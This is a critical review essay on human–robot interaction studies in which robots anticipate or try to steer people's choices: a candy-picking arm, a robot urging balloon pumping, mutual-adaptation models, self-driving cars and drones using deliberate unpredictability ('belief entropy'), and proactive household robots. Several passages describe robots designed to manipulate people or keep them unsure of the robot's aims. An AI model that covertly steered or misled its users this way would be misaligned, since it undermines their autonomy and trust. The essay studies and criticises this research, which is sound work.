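Neither the helpful nor the adverse movement measurably drew people towards the bin that the arm approached. In the third round, 14 of the 33 people in the helpful group (42%) chose the predicted favourite, which the arm had approached, compared with 11 of 33 (33%) in the still-arm group. This difference is not statistically significant. The adverse group was also not significantly more likely to choose the bin that the arm approached than the still-arm group was to choose its lowest-ranked bin.

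One comparison did reach significance. People in the helpful group were more likely than those in the adverse group to take the bin that the arm approached (p = 0.028). Newman and colleagues present this as a sign that the two movements differed in the way they intended. The same gap would appear if the arm had no effect on anyone, so it doesn't show that people followed the robot when it was helpful and refused when it wasn't.

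The second round shows why. The arm stayed still, and 44% of people chose the bin ranked first. Since 80% chose one of the top two, the remaining 20% chose the bin ranked last. Now suppose that people choose in exactly the same way in the third round and pay no attention to the arm. When it approaches the top-ranked bin, 44% of them will seem to accept its suggestion. When it approaches the bottom-ranked bin, only 20% will. That is a gap of 24 percentage points with no influence at all. The helpful group's choices also look almost identical to the choices people made when nothing moved:

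| | Chose bin ranked first | Chose bin ranked second | Chose bin ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round, arm still (99 people) | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Third round, helpful group (33 people) | 42% | 36% | 21% |

The gap in acceptance between the two groups mostly measures how well gaze predicts choice. It would not necessarily widen if the arm's movement also influenced people. If the arm made people more likely to choose whichever bin it approached, and did so equally strongly for each bin, acceptance would rise in both groups and the gap would stay roughly the same.

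One objection to this explanation is that in the third round, the software's guesses for the still-arm group were right 33% of the time, no better than chance. If gaze didn't predict choices in that round, a working predictor can't explain the gap. However, 11 correct guesses out of 33 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so the predictor may have been working as well as before. And if gaze didn't predict choices, the arm was in effect approaching an arbitrary bin in both groups, and it is hard to see why people would accept one arbitrary suggestion more readily than another. Perhaps they were pleased to see the arm go where they had been looking, as some participants noticed it did. The experiment can't rule this out, but it gives no particular reason to prefer this explanation.

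### How large an effect could the experiment have detected?

With larger groups, the lack of a significant effect would be stronger evidence that the silent arm doesn't influence choices. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. With 33 people per group and the usual 5% threshold for significance, this experiment had that chance only for effects of a little over 30 percentage points or more. For an effect that large, the share of people choosing the predicted favourite would have had to double, from 33% to about 67%. Half of the people who would otherwise have chosen a different candy would have had to switch.

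A much smaller effect would still matter, because a robot barista that changed one order in ten would change many orders over a year. The researchers would have needed about 370 people per group to detect a 10-point rise reliably. They found a 9-point difference, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −14 to +32 points. The result is therefore compatible with the arm's movement making some people avoid the bin it approaches, and also with it leading almost a third of people to switch to that bin.

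The study would have been more sensitive with the same 99 people if the arm had approached a random bin every time. An arm with no influence would then match people's choices one time in three, whatever their tastes, and 99 people would be enough to detect a rise of about 14 percentage points. Nobody would need to know what a participant was going to choose, so the observer's paradox would hardly arise. Newman and colleagues tied the movement to gaze because they wanted to study anticipation specifically. They could still have recorded gaze and checked afterwards whether people followed the arm more often when it approached the bin their gaze predicted.

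Even a larger sample could miss the robot's influence, because opposite reactions can cancel out. Suppose that in a group of 33, five people switch to the bin that the arm approaches and five others switch away from it. The robot has changed ten choices, but the share of people choosing that bin stays the same, so an experiment that compares only group averages would find no influence.

The paper also contains numerical errors. Newman and colleagues recruited 118 people and excluded 21, which leaves 97, not 99. For the significant comparison, they report a chi-squared statistic of 0.242 with p = 0.028. With two groups and two outcomes, a statistic of 0.242 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.62, and a p-value of 0.028 requires a statistic of about 4.8. The statistics for the two comparisons with the still-arm group don't match their p-values either.

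These mistakes probably don't affect the main conclusion. Recalculating the helpful comparison from 14 and 11 people out of 33 gives a p-value of about 0.45, which is still far from significant. For the comparison between the helpful and adverse groups, a p-value near 0.028 would be about right if five or six people in the adverse group took the bin that the arm approached. The expected number with no influence is between six and seven. So if the p-value is correct, the adverse result is also close to what people would have done without the robot.

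### Second thoughts

The experiment offers some evidence that people reconsidered their choice and then made it anyway. Newman and colleagues used each participant's gaze to calculate which bin the software would have predicted at each moment until the button press. In the still-arm group, these predictions became steadily more accurate as the choice approached. In the adverse group, their accuracy dropped sharply after the arm moved and recovered only near the end. Newman and colleagues suggest that the movement made people restart their decision.

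That is plausible, but a tracking error could also explain the result. The buttons lit up only after the arm had stopped, so people weren't simply watching it move. But the arm was now near one of the bins, and the tracker may have recorded looks at the arm as looks at the candy beside it. In the adverse group, this would have been the candy people were least likely to choose, so the error would have made the running prediction worse even if nobody had reconsidered. Newman and colleagues don't report a statistical test of the difference between the two curves.

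Many participants had probably not settled on a candy when the arm moved. After the experiment, the researchers trained a better predictor on its data. This predictor reached 90% accuracy about 1.5 seconds before people pressed the button. But people took almost four seconds on average to press the button after it lit up, and the arm had to move before that. Using only the gaze data available when the arm had to move, the better predictor was right 54% of the time in the second round and 45% of the time for the still-arm group in the third. If participants were still undecided, the arm could not have changed their decision, though it might have helped to form one.

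The better predictor also differed from the original on which movements were helpful. For seven of the 33 people in the helpful group, the arm approached the bin that the better predictor ranked last, and for another nine, the bin it ranked second. For these 16 people, the arm may not have anticipated what they wanted. Newman and colleagues reassigned everyone according to the better predictor and repeated their analysis, and the results did not change significantly.

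In a survey at the end, eight of the 66 people who had seen the arm move early reported no difference from the earlier rounds or only a minor one, such as the candy. The rest mentioned the movement. Several in the helpful group liked it and thought it made the robot more intelligent. Only people in the adverse group complained, including one who felt the robot seemed "annoyed with my choice".

Newman and colleagues conclude from the comments that some people changed their choice to match the robot's suggestion, some rejected the suggestion even when it matched what they wanted, and some ignored it. But only one of the comments they print describes an actual change of choice. This participant felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and says that because of this they picked a different bin from the one they originally wanted. It is unclear whether they switched to the middle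 bin or away from it.

The other participants kept to their choices. One noticed the arm in front of the candy they wanted and briefly considered taking another. They decided against it because keeping to their choice would make the robot's job easier, "even though it's a robot". Another would have taken the box the robot approached if they had wanted to save it work, but they did not like the colour of the wrapper. A third wrote that the robot "definitely influenced my decision" but that they would have chosen the same candy anyway. If this person is right, the robot affected their deliberation but not their choice.

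Two of these comments mention sparing the robot effort. Neither person seems to have thought that the robot knew better which candy they would like. A more accurate robot would not necessarily reduce this kind of influence, since people might still go along with its mistakes out of politeness. But participants volunteered the comments in an optional box, so we can't tell from them how common any of these reactions was.

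### Furniture that moves by itself

Newman and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with an apparently much stronger result, in which robots changed the intentions of 68% of 15 participants. In that experiment, Durdu, Erkmen and Erkmen (2016), in *Estimating and reshaping human intention via human–robot interaction*, observed people doing as they liked in a room with a worktable, a bookshelf, a coffee machine, a motorised chair and a small set of motorised steps. An experimenter in another room drove the chair and steps by remote control.

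Cameras recorded where each participant was and which way they were facing. A hidden Markov model, which infers something unseen from a sequence of observations, used these recordings to estimate which of four things the participant intended to do: get a book, rest at the worktable, get a coffee or explore the robots. It made one estimate when the furniture started to move and another afterwards. If the estimate changed to the intention the experimenter was aiming for, the researchers counted the participant's intention as "reshaped". In their main example, a participant was busy with a computer at the worktable when the steps moved in front of the bookshelf. The participant tried to work out what had happened, then got up and went to get a book.

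It is unclear what the 68% refers to. The figure does not appear in the text of the 2016 article, where Durdu and colleagues present their overall result as a graph of how well the reshaping worked over participants' time in the room. It can't be a simple count of the 15 participants, because 68% of 15 is 10.2. It may be an average or a single point taken from the graph. Durdu and colleagues report that the method failed with some participants, who went for coffee, inspected the robots or did not respond.

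Durdu and colleagues describe no sessions in which the furniture stayed still, so there is no baseline for the percentage, whatever it measures. People left in an unfamiliar room with nothing in particular to do will eventually get up from the table, and some will go to the bookshelf. In *Morphing Estimated Human Intention via Human-Robot Interactions*, an earlier report on what appears to be the same experiment, Durdu, Erkmen and colleagues (2011) built into their model the assumption that people seldom change intention in the middle of an action. They did not measure how often their participants, 15 students aged 18 to 24, changed activity when nothing moved.

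Curiosity could explain much of the rest. Most people would probably go and look at a set of steps that had just crossed the room by itself. A camera would record this as a walk towards the bookshelf, and the model might classify it as an intention to get a book. Durdu and colleagues acknowledge that the first movements attracted attention because participants did not know what the robots were for, and that most people no longer changed their intentions easily once they understood the robots. In *Reshaping Human Intentions by Autonomous Sociable Robot Moves Through Intention Transients*, a thesis from the same university, Görür (2014) uses curiosity deliberately. The robots' first moves are meant to arouse the person's curiosity and gain their trust, and only later moves lead the person towards the activity the designer has chosen.

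To check the model's estimates, the experimenter watched the video with each participant afterwards and compared the estimates with what the participant remembered intending. This could catch some errors, but it can also lead people to make up a sensible reason for something they did on impulse, which is why Newman and colleagues avoided asking for explanations during their experiment.

### Walking to a different delivery point

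The more recent *Visual Proactivity* tested a robot that tried to change where people went by moving. Thirty people carried an object to one of four delivery points, with obstacles in between, and a mobile robot came to meet them. Each person made 12 deliveries, four each with a reactive, an anticipatory and a proactive robot. The first two steered much like those in Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu's handover experiment. The proactive robot compared the delivery point the person seemed to be heading for with the point nearest to itself. If the two differed, it drove towards a position between them to hint that the point nearest the robot would be better. If the person kept going and the disagreement became large enough, the robot slowed down and asked which point they preferred.

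The researchers grouped the recorded paths by shape. In one cluster, people first headed for one of the two outer points and then turned towards one of the two points nearer the robot. This cluster made up 54% of the proactive robot's trials to the nearer points. In another 30%, the robot gave way and went to meet the person where it had predicted they would go, and in the remaining 16% it had to ask.

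The 54% is a share of the trials to the two nearer points, not of all trials with the proactive robot. If it covers only trials that ended at those points, it leaves out everyone who ignored the hint and carried on to an outer point. The researchers also don't report how often people changed course in the same way with the reactive and anticipatory robots. Someone walking round an obstacle may start towards an outer point and then turn inwards whatever the robot does. The researchers recorded the same people's paths with all three robots, so they could make this comparison with their existing data.

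Participants noticed that the proactive robot was trying to guide them. They rated its influence on their decisions significantly higher than that of the other two robots. One person thought at first that it was going to the wrong place and then realised that it was "guiding me by its movements". These ratings are better evidence of influence than the 54%, because the same people rated all three robots. But they measure how people felt, and the candy experiment's third participant shows that someone can feel influenced without choosing differently. Trials with the proactive robot also took 8.3 seconds longer on average, although it was meant to suggest a more efficient meeting place.

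Even if the robot changed where people went, it probably did not change what they wanted, because the experimenters had indicated which delivery point to walk to and participants had no personal reason to favour any of them. Participants may have turned towards the robot only to be polite.

To test for a lasting change of preference, a researcher could offer the same choice again later with the robot switched off. In the candy experiment, someone who had taken the robot's bin to save it trouble would presumably go back to their own favourite. Someone who had come to prefer the robot's candy would choose it again, although habit could have the same result. None of these three experiments did this.

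### Standing by and speaking up

The robots in these experiments tried to influence people mainly by moving, but the one in *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) used speech. In that study, 180 psychology students inflated balloons on a computer screen. Each pump added a penny to the student's winnings for that balloon. Students could stop and collect the money at any time, but they lost it if the balloon burst, which could happen at any pump. A third of the students played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then said nothing. For the rest, Pepper also urged them on, with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?", whenever they stopped before 50 pumps or a balloon burst.

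The silent robot made no detectable difference to how often students pumped. Students whom the robot urged on pumped more, with a median about 1.2 times that of either other group, and more of their balloons burst. After a burst, students playing alone tended to pump less on the next balloon, but those with the urging robot did not.

Unlike the furniture and delivery experiments, this experiment included a group that did the same task without the robot's intervention. It also assigned students to groups at random. It shows that a robot can change people's decisions on the spot by talking to them, but not that a robot can do so by moving early. The candy arm's movement falls somewhere between Pepper's talking and its silent presence, because the arm pointed to a particular bin, while the silent Pepper gave no sign of what the student should do.

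The urging may also have worked partly because it was good advice. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, so players would earn the most on average by aiming for 64 pumps. Pepper encouraged people who stopped before 50, and the students it encouraged earned about a fifth more than those who played alone. Some of them may have given in to pressure against their own judgement, while others may have concluded, correctly, that they had been stopping too soon. The number of pumps alone can't be used to tell these cases apart.

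## Can a robot steer a person over many interactions, and does the effect last?

The candy arm had one chance to affect what each person chose. A robot that works with the same person repeatedly can record how they respond when its plan differs from theirs, and use this to decide when to persist with its own. The person also learns, and may work out when they can safely ignore the robot.

Several research groups have built robots that influence people on purpose. Some robots change a single action, such as whether a driver brakes. Others change a person's strategy for reaching a goal they already have, or their understanding of the robot or the task. Fewer experiments try to change the goal itself.

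### A robot that pushes until the person refuses

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) consider a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot does better facing the door, because its forward sensor has a clear view. A person who doesn't know this may prefer to turn the table the other way. The job goes less well if the robot always follows the person, but if it never does, the person may stop trusting it and eventually stop using it.

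Their solution is a model of mutual adaptation, which treats each way of doing the task as a "mode". When the person and the robot follow different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode with a certain probability, called their adaptability. A person with an adaptability of 0 never switches, and one with an adaptability of 1 switches at once. The model assumes that the person reacts only to the last few steps. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which uses the same model, defends this assumption by arguing that someone carrying a table has little time to think.

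Suppose that everyone has an adaptability of 0.4. The first disagreement moves 40% of people to the robot's way, and the second moves 40% of those who are left. The share who have switched after three disagreements is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

or about 78%. Each disagreement moves only a minority of the people who are still holding out, but a robot that keeps disagreeing gets its way with most of them.

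The result is different if people vary in adaptability. Suppose half never switch and the other half have an adaptability of 0.8. The first disagreement still moves 40% of people, but three disagreements move just under 50%, and more disagreements can never move more than half. The robot therefore needs to estimate each person's adaptability from how that person responds.

Suppose the robot starts by treating adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely. Each time the person refuses to switch, the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the lower values. The table shows how the robot's estimate changes and whether it should push again.

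| Refusals so far | Estimated chance that the person switches next time | Expected gain from pushing once more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.18 |
| 1 | 25% | −0.07 |
| 2 | 17% | −0.15 |

The last column uses the rewards from a later experiment by the same group. The robot got 11 points for reaching the goal it ranked higher, 10 for reaching the person's goal, and a penalty of 0.32 for each step of open disagreement. Another push gains 1 point if it works but incurs the 0.32 penalty either way, so this robot pushes once and then gives way. With a penalty of 0.16, it would push up to three times.

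The real calculation is more complicated because the robot plans further ahead and can't always tell which goal the person is pursuing. But how long it resists the person still depends on a penalty its designers chose.

The model also doesn't account for people who resist because the robot is trying to steer them. In the model, disagreement either moves a person towards the robot's way or leaves them where they were. But Newman and colleagues believed that some people in the candy experiment had rejected the arm's suggestion even when it matched what they wanted.

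### Carrying a table

To test the model, Nikolaidis and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 69 people did a simulated version of the table-carrying task, with the robot on video. They compared the mutually adaptive robot with two others. One always kept to the best strategy for the task. The other had gone through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so the person can demonstrate what they prefer.

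Participants were significantly more likely to change their strategy with the mutually adaptive robot than with the cross-trained one, and they rated its performance no worse. They also found it more trustworthy than the robot that never gave way.

The participants changed their strategy here. The paper calls the two ways of turning the table Goal A and Goal B, but both serve the same goal of getting the table out of the room. Giving way was also easy for the participants, since nobody had to walk backwards through a real door.

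In two further experiments, the researchers tested whether a person's willingness to adapt changes over time and whether it carries over to other tasks. They expected that people who had refused to adapt would come to trust a robot that gave way to them, and would then be more willing to follow it. One experiment, in which 43 people carried the table repeatedly, did not support this. In the other, with 58 people, those who had not adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they and a robot had to pass each other in a hallway.

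That second result suggests that a person's tendency to give way to robots is partly a stable trait. If so, a robot that insists only with people who tend to give way will overrule the same people across tasks. They may be the people who care least about how the task gets done, or they may just dislike arguing with a machine, and the model's measure of adaptability doesn't distinguish between the two.

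### Which bottle to pick up

A person carrying a table with a robot can stop the robot by holding firm, because the table doesn't move when the two push in opposite directions. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can't do this, because only the robot moves the arm. A robot that maximised task performance alone would ignore the user completely. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) therefore added the penalty for disagreement when they adapted the model to an assistive arm in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*.

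The penalty is larger when the arm's movement shows more clearly that the robot is heading for a different goal from the user's. If there are two bottles on a table, moving forward could be a reach for either, so the robot is penalized less for it than for moving sideways towards the one the user doesn't want. The penalty therefore somewhat favors movements towards a different goal that the user is less likely to notice, although in the model such movements are also less likely to make the user switch.

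The effect appeared in simulations, where some users ended up at the robot's preferred bottle even though their adaptability was 0, meaning they never give way to the robot. This happened because they had begun by moving straight forward. By the time the robot had inferred that they would not switch, the arm was already close to its preferred bottle, so the robot kept going.

The researchers then tested the arm with 51 people, who had to clear two bottles off a table. They asked each participant which bottle the robot should pick up first and set the robot to prefer the other one. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots. One always went for the bottle it was set to prefer, one followed the participant's preference, and one used mutual adaptation.

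With the mutually adaptive robot, 12 of 16 participants steered to the robot's bottle at least once, and 9 of them did so in the final trial. With the robot that followed their preference, only 2 of 17 participants ever changed bottles. In interviews, only one of the people who had switched with the mutually adaptive robot gave a reason unrelated to the robot's actions. The difference between the two groups makes it fairly clear that the robot's behaviour caused the switching.

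These participants changed their goal if the goal was the bottle they were steering towards, but only the order of their work if the goal was to clear the table. Their original preference was probably weak. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the participants had chosen one only because the experimenters asked them to. Someone reaching for a particular medicine would presumably be harder to redirect.

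Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that mutual adaptation improved the team's performance, but they measured performance by the points they had assigned to each bottle. The robot's bottle was worth more only because the participant had picked the other one. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this research, acknowledges that a robot that never adapts achieves the best performance "by definition". The improvement therefore means only that more people ended up at the robot's bottle.

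Participants rated their trust in the mutually adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for the robot that always followed its own plan. Trust did not differ significantly between the mutually adaptive robot and the one that followed people's preferences, but with groups of 16 and 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

Another problem with comparing the groups is that some of the distrust toward the robot that never gave way may have come from surprise. The researchers warned the other two groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't report warning this group.

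High trust also doesn't show that people were right to follow the robot. The participants couldn't check whether the other bottle was better, and in this experiment it wasn't. A robot that gives way when people object may keep their trust while steering everyone who doesn't object towards an arbitrary option.

### Drivers who stopped giving way

The mutual-adaptation model assumes that a person's adaptability stays fixed throughout the task, so in the model the tenth disagreement is as persuasive as the first. That assumption may be reasonable for a few minutes of work, but *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) found that people became harder to influence as they got to know a robot.

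Their robot was a simulated self-driving car that tried to slow down a human driver. It planned its movements as the leader in a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. For each sequence of movements it could make, the car predicted how a driver trying to maximize their score would respond. It then chose the sequence whose predicted response best served its own goal.

Suppose the car can stay in its lane or merge in front of the driver. If it stays, the driver's best response is to keep going at full speed. If it merges, the best response is to brake, because drivers earn points for progress but lose 100 for a collision. The car gets a higher reward when the driver goes slower, so it merges.

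In this calculation, the driver accepts the car's plan as settled and reacts to it. In reality, both move at the same time. The car also loses points in a collision, so a driver who realises that it will avoid a crash can keep going.

Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing a response from a menu. Another 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the robot car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. To prevent people from getting better at driving during the experiment, the researchers had participants practise without the robot car until they reached expert-level scores.

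The online participants passed the car significantly more often in their final encounters than in their first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely given way to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The 10 drivers travelled significantly further in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings. The car therefore influenced what people did, but its influence declined within a single experiment.

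Sagheb and colleagues attribute the decline to anticipation, which seems likely. But no group drove alongside a car that wasn't trying to influence them, so some of the decline may have come from drivers growing bolder around any car.

It is also uncertain whether an assistive robot's influence would decline in the same way. The car's aim conflicted with the drivers' aims, and they lost points every time they gave way, so they had good reason to learn how to avoid doing so. In the bottle experiment, people lost nothing by giving way. A user who finds that following the robot usually works out well may follow it more readily over time.

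In the bottle experiment, three of the 12 people who had steered to the robot's bottle at some point did not do so in the final trial. They may have learned that the robot would give way if they kept resisting, but three people are too few to establish a trend.

If influence declines with each disagreement, the calculation for 0.4 overstates the effect of persistence. Suppose each disagreement is half as persuasive as the one before, with switching probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Three disagreements would then lead 57% of people to switch, instead of 78%.

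### Keeping people guessing

Sagheb and colleagues proposed three ways to maintain a robot's influence, all of which make the robot harder to predict. The simplest adds random variation to its movements. The second rewards the robot for taking a different path each time. The third, which they call belief entropy, rewards it for keeping the person unsure of its objectives, for example whether it wants to avoid a collision.

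The researchers first tried these methods on five kinds of simulated driver, some of which imitated the people in the driving experiment. Belief entropy slowed every kind of driver significantly more than either the original method or random variation did.

They then tested it with 11 people who walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks to build a tower, while a drone crossed their path. Each person encountered two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The original version backed off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy version switched at random between a smaller distance and a larger one.

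The researchers measured the drone's influence by how long it spent backing away. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time doing so, and they conclude that it was better at getting people to yield. But a drone that waits until someone is very close before it backs away may spend less time in reverse even if the person walks exactly as before. Their statistical test also treated more than 300 repeated measurements from 11 people as independent, which exaggerates how certain the result is.

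The original drone's influence did not clearly decline. The drone spent more time in reverse during its last eight crossings than during its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Even if belief entropy works, it is a poor fit for assistive robots. Sagheb and colleagues write that such a robot may "mislead" people. A driver can steer away from a car whose intentions are unclear, but someone who relies on a robot arm to bring a fork to their mouth can't easily move away from it and needs to know what it will do next.

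The researchers partly limit the risk by requiring their random variation to keep the robot's expected reward above a threshold, so that the variation doesn't cause a collision. But in the drone's objective, a collision is only a 10-point penalty, which the planner weighs against speed.

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) take a stricter approach in *Robots that learn to safely influence via prediction-informed reach-avoid dynamic games*. In a reach-avoid game, the robot has to reach a target while staying out of dangerous states, so extra speed can't make up for a collision. But this kind of safety is physical, and it would not prevent an arm from gently steering its user to the wrong bottle.

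### Changing what people understand

A robot can also change what people do by changing what they learn. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people have a mental model of how a robot works, what will happen next and what they themselves want. People update this model based on what they see, which includes the robot's actions, so those actions affect how the model changes.

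Suppose someone is steering a robot arm that always drifts slightly left. At first they expect it to go where they point, but after watching it drift, they start to aim a little to the right. A robot that can predict this learning can speed it up by exaggerating the drift for a while, which makes the drift easier to notice.

Tian and colleagues recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm without help, and trained a neural network to estimate how each person's understanding of the arm changed from moment to moment. The robot then used this network to choose movements that would make the person's understanding more accurate.

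Another 10 people took part in the main experiment. They pointed with a finger in front of a webcam to guide the arm around four targets, with a drift the researchers had added in software. In one condition, the arm followed their commands. In the other, it carried out an equal blend of their command and the robot's teaching movement (a = 0.5 in the earlier blending formula). Each participant made three one-minute attempts in each condition, and the direction of the drift changed each time the condition changed.

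With the teaching robot, people's own commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones, but they did not rate themselves as having learned faster or understood the arm better. Tian and colleagues suggest that a few minutes may have been too short for people to notice the difference. People may also have adjusted their movements to the drift without becoming better able to explain it, in which case "understanding" is too strong a word.

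People's reports are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a robot has influenced them. One person in the candy experiment felt influenced by the arm but kept to their choice, while these participants steered better without noticing that they had learned more.

The same paper also covers influence on goals, but only with simulated people. In one simulation, a person steers an arm to put an object in one of three trays and doesn't notice that only one has enough room. In another, the person moves the arm straight towards a cup, although approaching it from above would give a better grip. The robot's objective was to complete the task while interfering as little as possible, and didn't include changing the person's mind.

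Because the robot could predict that the simulated person would learn, it pushed hard at the start to save effort later. The person changed their mind, and the robot then had less to do. A robot that assumed people never change their minds pushed too weakly to change anything, and eventually just followed the person's commands.

This shows that a robot can influence people even if its designer didn't give it that aim. A robot designed to finish a task efficiently, and able to predict how people learn, may influence them as a means to that end. The simulation can't show that real people would respond this way, because the researchers programmed the simulated people to adjust their goals in response to what the arm did. The researchers also assumed that the robot's judgment was better than the person's.

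In the tray example, the person's goal arguably never changed. They presumably wanted to put the object somewhere it would fit, and found that two of the trays were too full. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe their simulated people as having a constant objective and changing only their subgoals. The difference matters in practice because a robot that has noticed a full tray can point this out and leave the decision to the user, which gives the user more information and more say than pushing the arm towards another tray.

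### Drawing out a goal

The robots in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* influence people in order to find out what they want. They look for "critical decision points", situations where people with different goals would do different things next.

When a person and a robot cook together, the robot may not know whether the person is making a salad or a stew. Seeing them fetch an onion doesn't help, because both recipes need one, but if they put kale in a pan, the meal is almost certainly a stew. Like the recipe-switching robot described earlier, this one does the shared steps itself so that the person gets sooner to a step that shows which meal they are making.

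The researchers tested this on 30 recipes with simulated cooks. A meal took an average of 18.7 steps with none wasted. The new method added 0.7 steps, while three other methods added 7 to 11, mostly because they led the robot to act on wrong guesses. Two demonstrations with a physical robot gave similar results, but one of the researchers played the cook.

The method changes the person's strategy for making a meal but doesn't try to change which meal they make. Someone who would have made stew should still end up with stew. If the method changed their goal, they might make a salad instead.

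The experiments can't show that the goal stays the same, however, because the researchers assumed that it would. A real cook might not have decided what to make yet. If the robot has already fetched everything that a salad and a stew have in common, that cook has to choose now, perhaps before checking what else is in the fridge. The robot may then record a goal as discovered when the person has only just formed it.

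A robot can also get a person to reveal their goal and then use it against them, without changing the goal. In the paper's other test, a robot played hide-and-seek against a second robot that a person steered. The seeker showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a place where the possible escape routes split. It then moved out of sight and watched which route the hider took. In a laboratory version, with a researcher steering the hider along planned routes, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with 66 and 51 for two simpler methods.

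### What remains when the robot stops

The results differ in what the robot changed and in whether real people were involved.

| Experiment | Who took part | What shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Table-carrying, Nikolaidis and colleagues | 69 people online | Strategy |
| Two bottles, Nikolaidis and colleagues | 51 people with a robot arm | Goal, if each bottle counts as one; otherwise strategy |
| Driving, Sagheb and colleagues | 45 people online, 10 in person | Action, less so by the end |
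| Drone crossings, Sagheb and colleagues | 11 people | Action, measured through the drone's own movements |
| Steering with drift, Tian and colleagues | 10 people | Understanding, inferred from steering |
| Trays and cup, Tian and colleagues | Simulated people | Goal and preferred path, as programmed |
| Cooking and hide-and-seek, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* | Simulated people and a researcher | Strategy, with the goal fixed by assumption |

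Only the bottle experiment comes close to showing that a robot changed a real person's goal, but it involved three trials and a preference people had formed minutes earlier. The "long-term" interaction in the driving experiment consisted of 36 short encounters. None of these experiments followed users for weeks or measured what people asked for after the robot stopped helping.

Tian and colleagues counted on the effect being short-lived. Between the two conditions, they had participants practise with the ordinary arm to "reset" their picture of how it moved. If brief practice was enough to do that, the effect of the teaching may not have lasted long. They did not retest participants on the drifting arm after the teaching ended.

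A more useful experiment for home robots would count each user's requests for a few weeks before the robot starts to anticipate them, and again after it goes back to waiting for commands. It would need a comparison group whose robots never anticipate requests, since people's habits change over a few months anyway.

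## What happens when the robot's help changes the behaviour it predicts?

A home robot that anticipates requests for weeks at a time has to keep learning its user's habits, usually by recording what happens in the home. Once it starts to help, it causes some of the events it records. If it sets out a cereal bowl every morning and the user eats cereal, the record will show a cereal habit, even if the user didn't have one before. Training on this record makes the robot more likely to set out the bowl.

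### Learning a household's routine

Robots can learn routines by tracking objects. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, Patel and Chernova (2022) predict which objects people will move, and where to, so that the robot can move them first. They created HOMER, a dataset that tracks the objects in five simulated households for more than 50 days.

Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023) built on this approach in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*. Their neural network, SLaTe-PRO, also considers the user's current activity and what happened earlier in the day. If the user had breakfast two hours ago, for example, it is less likely to predict another one. They trained it on 60 days from each of three simulated households and tested it on another 10 days. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted moves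 that were right with the share of actual moves that the network predicted. A perfect score is 1.

SLaTe-PRO scored 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the 2022 method. Its score rose to 0.60 when it could ask a question before each prediction, such as whether the user was about to have dinner. It did best on strict habits, scoring 0.97 for toothpaste in one household, which the user moved at almost the same time every day. It scored 0.43 for objects involved in activities whose starting times varied by more than an hour.

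In this offline evaluation, the program received the true record so far every ten minutes of simulated time and predicted the next half hour. The researchers compared the prediction with the record, then moved to the next step of the same record. Wrong predictions therefore had no consequences, such as someone having to deal with a misplaced bowl.

### Misplaced bowls and spare minutes

In their 2026 framework, Patel and Chernova argue that such tests miss two ways that help changes later behaviour. One is that the robot leaves objects in new places. If it puts the bowl on the counter when the user wanted it on the table, the user has to fetch it or eat at the counter. The kitchen also now differs from the ones in the training data, which makes the robot's next prediction less reliable.

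Help also frees time, as it did for the busy cook who made an omelette once the robot took over the toast. The robot then had to assist with a breakfast that had never appeared in its data.

Patel and Chernova give a mathematical result for each effect. For misplaced objects, they assume that the robot makes an error at each step with a starting probability e, and that every error permanently adds a fixed amount k to that probability. After S = (1 − e)/k errors, the robot is wrong every time. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it has reached this state by step

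t = [(√(L/2) + √(L/2 + 4eS)) / (2e)]²

where L is the natural logarithm of 1/δ.

Suppose the robot starts with a 10% error rate and each error adds one percentage point. The rate reaches 100% after 90 errors, and the formula gives a 95% chance that this happens by about step 1,350. If a step is ten minutes and the robot works 18 hours a day, that is twelve and a half days. This bound is loose because the proof uses the original 10% error rate throughout. If the rate rises as it does in the model, the robot reaches 100% after about 235 steps on average, or a little over two days.

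The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing ever lowers the error rate. Under that assumption, even an excellent robot eventually fails completely if its starting error rate is above zero. In a real home, the user puts the bowl back, and the robot may learn from the mistake. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about uncorrected mistakes than as a forecast. In Patel and Chernova's own simulations, several robots keep saving their users work.

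### The goals a person forms in response

For the second effect, Patel and Chernova write H(p) for the goals a user forms in response to the robot's policy p, the rule it uses to choose actions. V(p, g) is the net value to the user when the robot follows policy p and the user pursues goals g. The goals in the recorded data are g₀.

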